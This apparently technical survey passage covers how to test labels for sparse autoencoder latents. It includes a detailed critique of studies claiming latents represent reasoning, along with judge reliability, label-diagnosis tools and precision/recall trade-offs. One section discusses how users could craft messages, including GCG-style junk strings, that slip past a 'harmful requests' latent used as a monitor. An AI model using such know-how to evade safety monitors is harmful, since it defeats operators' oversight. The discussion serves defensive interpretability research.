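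The existing systems guard against over-fitting to different degrees. He and colleagues evaluate on new latents and use different prompts for the evaluation texts than for the training reward, which should catch an explainer that has learned the quirks of one prompt. It wouldn't catch labels that are too narrow, since the main evaluation rewards the same thing as the training. *SAGE* computes predictive accuracy on passages the explainer was not given. The small gains on that score are a more cautious guide to the value of revision than the large gains on generative accuracy. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use the same seven measures to guide the revisions and to pick the winner.

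A held-out set also needs replacing if the agent's label fails the final test and a researcher sends the failures back, because the agent then uses those passages to revise the label. Activating passages are easy to replace for a common latent, because the corpus record may hold thousands. But if a latent fires only a few dozen times in 10 million tokens, the researcher has to divide those passages between writing, revising and testing the label.

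## A worked case: latents said to represent reasoning

The labels tested so far mostly name words, phrases or topics, but some researchers have made the larger claim that certain latents represent reasoning. Such a latent could show when a model is working through a problem, and amplifying it might make the model reason more. But reasoning text has its own vocabulary and style, so a latent that responds only to these can look much like one that responds to the reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that would distinguish the two. None of the 248 latents in their main experiments passed as a reasoning latent.

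### How researchers picked the latents

The usual method selects as candidates the latents that are much more active on reasoning text than on other text. The reasoning text is often a chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the latents of two small Pythia models on math problems with and without a chain of thought. Copying a small set of latents from the chain-of-thought run into the other run made the answer more likely.

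In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for words that are far more common in the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than in reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten that suggest doubt, reflection or a change of approach. They then scored each of 65,536 latents in a dictionary for a smaller model derived from R1 by how much of the latent's activity falls near those words. They examined the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

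Ma and colleagues used the contrast method on two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and on the same R1-derived model, with the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues had trained. They ranked its latents themselves, so their results are not a direct test of the 46. For each model and layer they took 1,000 reasoning texts, either solutions to hard math problems or answers to general questions, and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile. Each text was at most 64 tokens long. They recorded a latent's highest value on each text and compared the two groups with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

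$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 100 latents with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and reasoning texts.

These latents only weakly distinguish reasoning text from ordinary text. In one setting, Ma and colleagues also ranked latents by how often they were more active on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary one, and the top 100 were more active on the reasoning text in about 67% of pairs. The candidate lists also depended heavily on which reasoning texts were used. For the same layer of the same Gemma model, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates chosen with math problems were also chosen with general questions. A latent for reasoning in general should tend to appear on both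 lists.

The short texts may also have influenced the choice of latents. Many of the samples in the paper's appendix come from the opening of a chain of thought, where the writer announces a plan. Latents that respond to such announcements would score well in this comparison even if they were inactive during the reasoning that follows.

### Three criteria for a reasoning latent

Ma and colleagues say that a latent must meet three criteria to count as a genuine reasoning latent:

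- **Reasoning specificity.** It activates reliably on reasoning in many domains and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It does not activate on non-reasoning text just because the text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance.** It stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording and tone but keeps the reasoning.

The contrast method at least roughly covers specificity. Ma and colleagues tested for spurious correlation by inserting tokens into ordinary text, and for invariance by having a language model write counterexamples.

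### Inserting the top tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active on average in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary 64-token texts, either at the start, scattered through the text, as a list or in place of random words. Other versions, for a total of eight, inserted two-token or three-token sequences or kept the words that usually come before the token. For each version, they compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, and they classified the latent by the version with the largest effect.

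Adding up the 14 main settings gives 1,400 candidates, with some latents counted more than once:

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 (26%) |

Depending on the setting, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded, or 29% to 75% if weak effects are excluded. Candidates from the older Gemma 2 models, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, responded much less. In two of the four Gemma 2 settings, only 43% of candidates responded at all, and no setting had more than six strongly token-driven latents.

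Taking the largest of eight effects could exaggerate the result, but probably not by much. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so even the cutoff of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. A more serious problem is that the comparison texts had nothing inserted, so a latent might respond to the oddness of a passage with three stray words in it. Inserting three random tokens into the comparison texts would have ruled this out.

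The size of the effect also varied a lot between latents. In one Gemma 3 12B setting, the median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 with inserted tokens and 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens closed only about a third of the gap. They closed nearly all of the gap between the averages, which were 417, 550 and 558, but a few very active latents dominate those averages.

If a latent responds to inserted tokens, that is good evidence that it detects words associated with reasoning. The latent could also respond to reasoning expressed without those words.

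### The search for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues passed the context-dependent latents to a search run by Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. If a setting had more than 20 such latents, they drew 20 at random. The search resembles the agent loops described earlier, but its purpose is to refute one fixed claim, that the latent represents reasoning:

1. Gemini receives the latent's top tokens, some reasoning samples that strongly activate it, and its value at every token of those samples. It proposes a hypothesis about the pattern that activates the latent.
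2. It writes five non-reasoning texts that contain the pattern.
3. It paraphrases reasoning samples that strongly activate the latent, keeping the reasoning but changing the vocabulary, syntax or style. It writes five of these as well.
4. A program runs all ten texts through the model under study and records the latent's highest value on each.
5. The cycle repeats until at least three texts of each kind have succeeded, or until ten rounds have passed.
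6. Gemini writes a final interpretation and decides whether the latent is a genuine reasoning latent or a confound, a pattern that merely accompanies reasoning.

Let $M$ be the latent's highest value on the original reasoning texts. A text $q$ succeeds if

$$a(q) > 0.5\,M \quad \text{(non-reasoning text)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad a(q) < 0.05\,M \quad \text{(paraphrased reasoning)}.$$

If $M$ is 600, a non-reasoning text has to push the latent above 300, and a paraphrase has to bring it below 30. These thresholds are strict enough to exclude weak activations on non-reasoning text and paraphrases that only halve the activation.

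The paraphrases are a fair test even for a latent that represents only one kind of reasoning, because each is a rewrite of text that activated the latent. In an earlier version of the study, Gemini wrote new reasoning text instead. A latent for backtracking could have failed that test just because the new text contained a different kind of reasoning.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine and classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 latents tested in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

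### What the counterexamples look like

The paper's appendix prints the counterexamples for 20 latents from one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Latent 4010 is active on solutions to simple word problems, including one about a girl called Olivia who has seven marbles and finds two more. It was just as active on this text about housework:

> First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner.

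The latent stayed inactive on a paraphrase of the marble solution that reaches the same answer by the same steps but begins, "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." Gemini concluded that the latent detects the phrase "First, I need to", whatever comes after it. The housework text and the paraphrase support this well, because only the housework text contains the phrase, although only the paraphrase solves the marble problem.

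A latent tied to a fixed phrase counted as context-dependent because the insertion test used sequences of at most three tokens, and this phrase is longer than that. "Context-dependent" here means only that short sequences were not enough to activate the latent.

Other counterexamples are less convincing. One text that Gemini counted as non-reasoning begins, "First, I need to hide before the guards come back." The narrator then works out how to reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a knife. Ma and colleagues' definition of reasoning includes deliberate planning, which is what the narrator is doing. If the passage counts as reasoning, the latent's activation on it is not a counterexample to the label.

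Some paraphrases have the opposite fault and leave out the reasoning. Latent 491 was active on a passage whose writer considers where ethical problems can arise in AI and decides to start with the training data. The paraphrase drops this deliberation and keeps only the conclusion that the risks are greatest in data collection, where systems can learn and amplify biases. A latent that tracked reasoning might well not activate on it.

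Gemini both wrote these texts and decided what they were evidence of. Ma and colleagues describe no independent judge who checked whether each text contained reasoning. A second judge would probably have rejected some of the counterexamples, and would then have had to decide whether enough remained for each latent.

### Why a sparsity penalty might favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. Suppose that every reasoning text contains a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and content that varies from text to text. The activation vector is then

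$$x = c\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $c$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is random and spread evenly over $n$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1, so $b$ sets the overall strength of the varied content.

The cue is a single component, so it survives the sparsity penalty's cutoff of $\lambda/2$ if $c$ is larger, though the penalty still lowers it by that amount. The varied content has the same total strength however many directions it covers, so each component has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. The theorem says that the average squared size of what survives is at most

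$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

For example, let $b$ and $c$ both be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.25. The cue keeps a value of 0.75. If the content covers four directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and 42% of the total squared size survives. If it covers 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1. The cutoff removes about 99 of the 100, and only 0.24% of the squared size survives (the theorem's upper limit is 1.4%). Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK autoencoders. With a fixed number of active latents, the share of the varied content they can capture shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows.

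To simplify, the analysis assumes that all the directions are perpendicular, that the dictionary already contains every one of them, and that the latent values are the best possible ones instead of a trained encoder's approximations. Its most important assumption is that every reasoning text uses all $n$ directions a little. Researchers train sparse autoencoders expecting the opposite, that only a few concepts are present at a time. If each text used just one of the 100 directions, at a strength of 1, the penalty would preserve that direction as well as it preserves the cue.

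In the theorem, $v_1$ can be any direction that stays the same across reasoning texts, not only one that represents a word. If a language model had a single direction meaning "this is reasoning", the penalty would favor that direction too. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that one latent captures the varied content of reasoning, but only the experiments can show whether the stable part is a word, a style or something deeper.

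### Whether anything could pass

Zero out of 248 is impressive only if a good latent would pass the search. Finding three counterexamples of each kind doesn't measure how often the label fails, and the search can find three even when the latent is good. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of the texts that fit its label, which is about the average sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found. Ten rounds produce 50 paraphrases, and about five of them would leave the latent inactive. If each paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least three failures is 89%.

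The search is harder with non-reasoning texts, because a well-labeled latent should rarely exceed half its maximum activation on text outside its label. But Gemini based the final verdict on all the evidence, so a latent could be called a confound without failing on both kinds of text.

The search was often short, which suggests that many of the exceptions were easy to find. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, fewer than the 248 in their main results. For 47, the search stopped after one round, so at least three of the first five texts of each kind had succeeded. Another 68 took two rounds. Three latents reached the limit of ten rounds, and for those the search may never have found three successful texts of each kind.

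Ma and colleagues did not run the same search on latents with undisputed labels. A latent for Arabic script would be a simple control. Gemini would write text in other scripts that might activate the latent, and paraphrase Arabic passages in Arabic. If most such latents survived the search, the failure of all 248 candidates would be strong evidence about reasoning latents in particular. If most failed too, the search would reject almost everything, and the result would be weak evidence about reasoning.

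Arabic script is an easy case, though, because anyone can see whether a text contains it. Latents with more abstract labels, such as sarcasm or legal disputes, would be closer to the reasoning latents. If those failed and the Arabic latent passed, the problem would be with abstract labels in general.

A second control would test whether a real reasoning detector can pass the search. Researchers could train a classifier to detect reasoning in texts where words like "wait" and "therefore" are equally common with and without reasoning, then run the search on the classifier's output as if it were a latent. If a detector trained to ignore those words still failed, the criteria would probably be too strict for any real detector.

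### A version of the test that measures rates

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built on this work with a test that a latent can partly pass. They trained several dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B. Two encode one token at a time, as usual. The others encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, which should make any single word matter less.

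They chose five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, where a writer revises an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. For each kind and each dictionary, they used 400 passages to find the latent that best detected it. They set a cutoff for that latent that at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents exceeded, then kept the latent and cutoff fixed. A language model then wrote two versions of each of 100 new passages. One kept the reasoning without the familiar cue words, and the other kept the cue words without the reasoning.

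The latents from both token-level dictionaries detected under 5% of the passages that backtrack without cue words. The best passage-level latent detected 66%, which, with 100 passages, is compatible with a true rate of roughly 56% to 75%. These results support Ma and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary dictionaries and measure how often one kind of failure occurs. They also suggest that part of the problem comes from training dictionaries on single tokens.

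The comparison puts the token-level latents at a disadvantage, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting removed words that had activated those latents from one set of passages and kept such words in the other, without doing the same for the passage-level latents. The improvement is also smaller when the scores are combined. The average of the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected, over all five kinds of reasoning, is 47% for the standard token-level dictionary and 59% to 64% for three versions of one passage-level design. A latent that never fired would score 50%.

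Even the latent that detected 66 of the 100 cue-free passages missed the other 34, so it could easily fail a search that stops after finding three paraphrases that don't activate it. It still detects backtracking far better than the token-level latents do.

### The evidence from the other side

The researchers who proposed reasoning latents don't appear to have published a direct reply. Their main evidence comes from amplifying latents while the model answers questions. When Galichin and colleagues amplified their best latent, accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a gain of seven percentage points from latents chosen for their effect on the model's reasoning strategy.

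Ma and colleagues found no such gain when they amplified three candidate latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on the same competition stayed at 26.7% for one and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the others, and accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell for all three. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and latents. Galichin and colleagues also tried all 46 latents on a math benchmark, where only nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, and kept the most promising ones.

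Amplifying a latent also provides little evidence about what activates it. A latent that makes the model write "wait" more often could lengthen its reasoning and improve its answers, even if the latent activates only on that word. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which replacing a model's end-of-thinking marker with "wait" raised its math scores.

Galichin and colleagues' most interesting evidence is when the latents appear. They trained a dictionary on a base model, then continued training it on the reasoning model derived from that base model, on reasoning text, or on both. None of the 46 latents was present at the start, and only 4% appeared with the base model and reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which was introduced first. If the latents detected only words like "wait", a dictionary trained on the base model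 with the same text should have contained them.

But a latent counted as present only if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in the new dictionary. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss a latent whose direction had shifted, and at least 40% of the 46 were missing even at the final stage. The model also learned to use "wait" in a new way during reasoning training, which could have changed how it processes the word. Testing the 46 latents on reasoning without cue words would address the question more directly.

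Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers chose by contrasting reasoning with ordinary text. They allow that some latents may respond to both cues and reasoning, and that a model's reasoning may be spread over many latents or represented in a form that no single latent captures. They also accept that latents chosen this way can be useful for controlling a model. They recommend treating such a contrast as a hypothesis and testing it with inserted tokens and paraphrases before labeling the latent "reasoning".

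## Whether the label, the latent or the test is at fault

Gemini's search rejected all 248 candidate reasoning latents, but the result alone doesn't show whether the latents, the label "reasoning" or the search was at fault. Every counterexample raises the same question. Suppose a latent labeled "legal disputes" fires on a sentence about a chess tournament. A researcher who concludes that the label is bad and needs replacing is assuming four things:

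1. The activation on this sentence is strong enough to matter.
2. The sentence really falls outside the label.
3. The people who rely on the label expect it to hold for sentences like this one.
4. A better label of reasonable length exists.

An apparent counterexample can have several causes. The activation may be very weak, such as 1% of the latent's maximum. The label may be vague, and the judge may have misread it. For example, a label about legal disputes arguably covers an appeal against a chess result. The sentence may be so unnatural that nobody expected the label to cover it. The latent may respond to several unrelated things, or, if the counterexample fits the label but doesn't activate the latent, the latent may miss part of a real concept. In either case, no short label would fit. The label itself is simply too broad or too narrow only when none of these explanations holds. It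 makes sense to check the test first, because rewriting a label to fit a faulty counterexample usually makes it worse.

### Weak activations and the intruder test

A researcher can check whether weak activations are responsible by raising the threshold and counting the off-label activations that remain at, say, 1%, 10% and 50% of the latent's maximum. If nearly all of them disappear by 10%, the label is accurate for strong activations, and it may be enough to note the range it covers.

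The weak activations may still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose, in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether readers can find a pattern in a latent's activations without a label. Each test has five passages of 32 tokens. Four come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, so they activate it at similar strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The reader has to pick it out, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

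The authors took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly scored lower than the humans, but the rank correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.85. Accuracy for the weakest activations was up to 20 points lower than for the strongest but well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable latents. Passages with weak activations therefore often show some of the latent's pattern, and a researcher needs to read a few before dismissing them.

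In a second experiment, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of its activations than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the weakest tenth among passages from the strongest 51% of the time. It found a strong passage among weak ones about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance, perhaps because the strong passage looked the most typical of the five. Many latents therefore respond to somewhat different text at different strengths.

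### Judges and random draws

To check the judge, a researcher can have a second model and a person classify the same texts without knowing whether the latent fired. If they agree that a text falls outside the label, the counterexample is valid. If they disagree, the label is vague on that text, and the text counts as undecided.

Models disagree most on borderline text. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how strongly natural texts express the concept in a label, and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and 45% of those in between. As with human raters, a small error rate can create many false silent matches. The 6.6% disagreement on texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept comes to about 16,000 texts, nearly as many as GPT-4o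 rated as clearly expressing a concept.

A model judge can agree with humans on most passages and still be unreliable on the hard ones, which make up most of what a search for counterexamples turns up. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a method for training autoencoders, reports that three annotators' predictions for 30 latents matched those of GPT-5 mini 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. This is probably because most test passages are easy, and the few hard ones determine which labels score higher.

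A low score can also result from the random choice of activating examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured the reliability of scores as the share of their variation that comes from stable differences between latents, where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 is poor. When only the draw of examples changed, the reliability of detection was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other, and that of simulation was about zero on both. When only the wording of the labels changed, both methods had a reliability above 0.8. Rewording a label therefore hardly affects its detection and simulation scores, but a new draw of examples can reverse the ranking of two latents. Fuzzing was unreliable in both cases.

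A change of corpus is harder to interpret, because a latent may respond to something found mainly in one kind of text. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. Individual counterexamples don't have this problem, since a latent's value on a given text is fixed.

### Text that nobody would write

A researcher can check whether the counterexamples depend on unnatural text by repeating the search with a strict fluency limit and the same amount of computation. If the search still finds counterexamples, unnatural text is not the explanation. If it finds none, the researcher has to decide whether the disfluent ones count as valid counterexamples.

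Strings of fragments that activate a latent only through interference arguably shouldn't count as counterexamples to its label. Explainers write labels from corpus passages, and researchers train the dictionaries on corpus text, so a label such as "legal disputes" summarizes how the latent behaves on that kind of text. No rewording of the label would cover these strings. If a search can find such strings for nearly every latent, they count equally against good and bad labels and don't help anyone choose between them.

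The reply is that labels used for oversight have to hold on inputs that nobody sampled. Li and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones, in which people have conflicting goals, and find that small edits to an input can change which latents fire. If a company uses a "harmful requests" latent to flag messages, its users choose the inputs, and some of them will look for messages that leave the latent inactive. Disfluent text is also a realistic threat, because GCG, the search algorithm that several methods for activating latents build on, was originally developed to write prompts that make models produce harmful output.

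The reply is much stronger for silent matches than for off-label activations. Any judge can see that a harmful request followed by a string of junk still fits the label, even if the latent doesn't activate. A string of pure junk that activates the latent only causes a false alarm. A new label wouldn't help much in either case, because the operator has a poor detector and needs to replace it or combine it with others.

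### Separating a bad label from a bad latent

If the activation is strong, the judges agree and the text is ordinary, then either the label is wrong or the latent is hard to describe. The most direct test is to rewrite the label and score the new one on text not used in the rewriting. If a short new label accounts for the counterexample and does at least as well elsewhere, the old label was at fault. If several explainers fail to produce such a label, the problem is probably the latent.

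The intruder test can help show whether the label or the latent is at fault. If people can find the intruder but no label works, the activations have a pattern that the explainers are missing. If people can't find it either, a better label probably doesn't exist. However, the intruder usually has nothing to do with the latent's subject, so the test is as lenient as scoring a label against random text. A high score means that the latent has some pattern, but a short label may still get the pattern's boundary wrong.

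Another approach is to compare several scores for the same label, because different faults lower different scores. Two of the scores that Puri and colleagues use are clarity, which depends on text written from the label, and responsiveness, which depends on natural passages that a model has rated for fit. A third, purity, measures whether the latent's strong activations occur only on text that fits the label. They illustrate the patterns with four latents:

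| What is wrong | Scores that are low |
|---|---|
| The label is close but imprecise ("belt" for "under someone's belt") | Clarity |
| The latent responds to "each" and to many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The label names the main concept, but the latent has others | Purity |
| The label is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

Low purity can therefore come from either a broad label or a latent with several meanings. The examples were also chosen to illustrate the patterns, and the paper doesn't test how often those patterns lead to the right diagnosis.

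### A diagnosis of 16,384 latents

In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers diagnosed a whole dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The paper's software shows 20 activating passages for each latent, five from each quartile of activation strength. It also shows labels from three explainers, with detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for each label, and groups the phrases on which the explainers agree. There is no correct answer to compare the labels with, so agreement between independent explainers serves as a rough sign of reliability.

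Each researcher first compared pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and marked pairs that split one concept at an arbitrary boundary. They then decided whether the labels fit the remaining latents. Where a label didn't fit, they chose between three causes: the explainers had missed a pattern in the form of the words ("missed syntax"), the explainers had missed a shared topic or tone ("missed context"), or the passages had no coherent pattern ("noisy activation"). Each researcher gave 85 to 106 latents a final category by hand, and classifiers trained on their choices sorted the rest.

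| Category | Where the fault lies | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | – | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation | Latent | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed syntax | Label | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | Label | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Arbitrary split | Latents | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If these figures are right, better explainers would fix the labels of fewer than one latent in ten, and fixing most of the other failures would require a better dictionary.

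The figures depend heavily on the classifiers, though. To check them, one of the authors and Claude Opus 4.8 categorized 233 latents that at least one researcher had categorized by hand. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. The three researchers together scored 0.62, but that reflects their own judgments, since each latent had at least one. The classifiers' choices scored between 0.23 and 0.29. A rule that used only the automatic scores reached 0.36, but it correctly identified only 10% of the noisy latents and put 58% of them in the well-explained category. The software had picked many of the 233 latents because they were ambiguous, so the classifiers may do better on ordinary ones, but nobody has measured that.

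Latents are also put in the "noisy activation" category when nobody finds a pattern. A latent that responds to several unrelated things could look noisy in 20 passages, and so could one that depends on distant context. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings, and those better described by their effect on the output, may need a category of their own. One of the three researchers wanted to type in text and see whether the latent fired, but the software only let them compare labels with existing passages.

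### Latents with several meanings

A researcher who suspects that a latent has several meanings can sort its activating passages into groups and label each one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) automates this. It samples passages at several high levels of activation, converts each to a sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), groups the embeddings by similarity and labels each group. If the labels are unrelated, as with Socrates and Los Angeles, the latent has several meanings and an accurate label must list them all. If the labels share a theme, the original label failed to capture it. The grouping algorithm always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even when the latent has only one meaning, so someone has to check that the groups really differ.

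Zhang and Wang looked for latents with several meanings that ordinary tests miss. They focused mainly on dominant latents, which supply a large share of the total activation on a typical token. In the dictionaries they studied, the ten latents that fire most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation. For each latent, a judge received a label and three passages on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active, and had to order the passages by how strongly the latent was active. Guessing gets the order right one time in six.

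Across more than 600 dictionaries, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it ran in the same direction in 65% of the dictionaries. It was widest for BatchTopK autoencoders, at 5.9 points, and slightly reversed for JumpReLU and Gated ones.

A lower score could mean that dominant latents have several meanings or that explainers label them badly. Zhang and Wang therefore trained 210 dictionaries on synthetic data with known concepts, where they could check each latent without a label or a judge. The dominant latents were again less likely to fire on only one concept. This is better evidence that the latents themselves partly cause the lower scores, though synthetic data may not closely resemble a language model's activations.

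### Concepts split between latents

A silent match can mean that the latent misses part of a real concept, through absorption or low sensitivity. A researcher can test this by checking which other latents are active on the silent match. If one of them has nearly the same decoder direction, the dictionary has probably divided the concept between the two latents.

A researcher in the DECODE study found such a pair. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". The second latent's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate, and the researcher saw the problem only after reading the two latents' passages side by side. If the first latent's label is "words beginning with 'sta'", then "state" is a silent match, because it fits the label but doesn't activate the latent. Either the label needs an exception for "state", or its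 users need to treat the two latents as one detector.

Zhang and Wang call a related pattern feature sharding, in which latents with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount. Labels written from the activating passages would describe the two contexts but not what the latents have in common.

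If no other latent with a similar direction is active, the dictionary may have no latent for that part of the concept, or the language model may not represent it there. A linear probe, like the one Chanin and colleagues trained to detect first letters, can help distinguish these cases. If the probe detects the concept in the activations, the dictionary is at fault.

### Labels in a stricter language

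If the judges disagree because a label is vague, the label needs clearer wording. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free prose with a small language for writing labels. Its basic elements are the symbol, which matches an exact string; the lexeme, which matches any form of a word; and the field, which matches anything in a category, such as colors. The explainer can put elements in sequence, allow alternatives, make an element optional or restrict the label to a context. A label for the latent that fires on "stop" after a negation could be `[:field negation:][:symbol stop:]`.

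Boggust and colleagues compared these structured labels with two kinds of prose label on 100 latents per layer from three dictionaries, using GPT-4o mini to write and score the labels. The structured labels were about as accurate and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the prose labels.

The larger difference between the structured and prose labels was in consistency. For some GPT-2 latents, the explainer wrote five labels, each from a different random sample of the latent's activating passages. The structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% for the two sets of prose labels. Some of the detail in a prose label therefore depends on which passages the explainer was given, or on chance in its phrasing, and a counterexample to such a detail shows little about the latent.

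They also ran a study with 24 AI experts and 12 latents that had both an accurate structured label and an accurate prose label. Given a label, each participant wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. They measured the gap between the latent's highest value on the three phrases and its value on the near miss. For nine of the 12 latents, the gap was at least as large with structured labels as with prose.

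One latent responds to variants of "expected to", but its prose label also included the claim that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant wrote a near miss that contained the phrase without predicting anything, and the latent fired strongly. This activation is arguably off-label under the prose label, but it is an ordinary match for the structured label, which specifies only a form of "expect" followed by "to".

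Prose labels worked better for two latents, one of which fires on days of the week within sentences. People given its structured label wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly, while those given the prose label, which mentioned specific events, wrote longer phrases. Fields can also be vague. A label for the category "musician" describes a latent that fires on names such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would wrongly expect the word "guitarist" to activate it. The stricter language removes much of the ambiguity about how the parts of a label combine, but a latent with many meanings still gets a long list of unrelated symbols.

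### Precision, recall and what the label is for

Whether a fault in a label matters depends on how people use the label. Some uses start from an active latent. A researcher who traces which latents contributed to an answer reads their labels to conclude which concepts were involved. Someone who switches off a latent expects to affect only the concept in its label. Off-label activations mislead both, so both need labels with high recall.

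Other uses depend on what happens when the latent is inactive. An operator who treats an inactive "harmful requests" latent as a sign of safety needs high precision, and so does someone who uses a latent to collect every document on a topic or to remove a concept completely. Silent matches undermine all three uses. The operator also wants few off-label activations, because people have to review each alert, but a false alert does less harm than a missed request.

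Narrowing a label usually trades recall for precision. It removes texts from the set that fits the label and leaves the latent's activations unchanged, so recall can fall or stay the same but never rise. Precision rises if the latent is active on a smaller share of the removed texts than of the texts that fitted the old label. Returning to the invented counts for the "stop" latent, which was active on 50 of 1,000 passages:

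| Label | Passages that fit | Of those, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about stopping or ending | 200 | 46 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| The word "stop" | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| "Stop" after a negation | 45 | 38 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Narrowing the label from "the word 'stop'" to "'stop' after a negation" removes 55 passages, only two of which activate the latent. Precision more than doubles and recall hardly changes, so nearly any user would prefer the narrower label. Narrowing it again removes 25 passages, 18 of which activate the latent. Precision reaches 1, but recall falls by almost half. This label suits someone who wants a phrase that is sure to activate the latent, but it would badly mislead someone reading a list of active latents. A dictionary could publish both a narrow and a broad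 label for the same latent, each with its precision and recall.

A single score for choosing labels has to fall both when a label is too broad and when it is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by doubling and halving the number of inputs that a correct label covers. Only five, including F1 and correlation over a uniform sample, reliably fell in both cases. A pipeline that selects labels by one of the other 13 can drift towards labels that are too broad or too narrow without any sign of it in the scores.

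### Labels that miss the effect on the output

Precision and recall measure when a latent fires, so a label can score perfectly on both without describing the latent's effect on the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analyze latents from the model's weights, without any activating text. They compare a latent's encoder weights with the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens that tend to activate it, and its decoder direction with the weights that produce the model's next-token scores to find the output tokens it promotes. A similar calculation with the next attention layer shows whether the latent affects which earlier tokens the model attends to.

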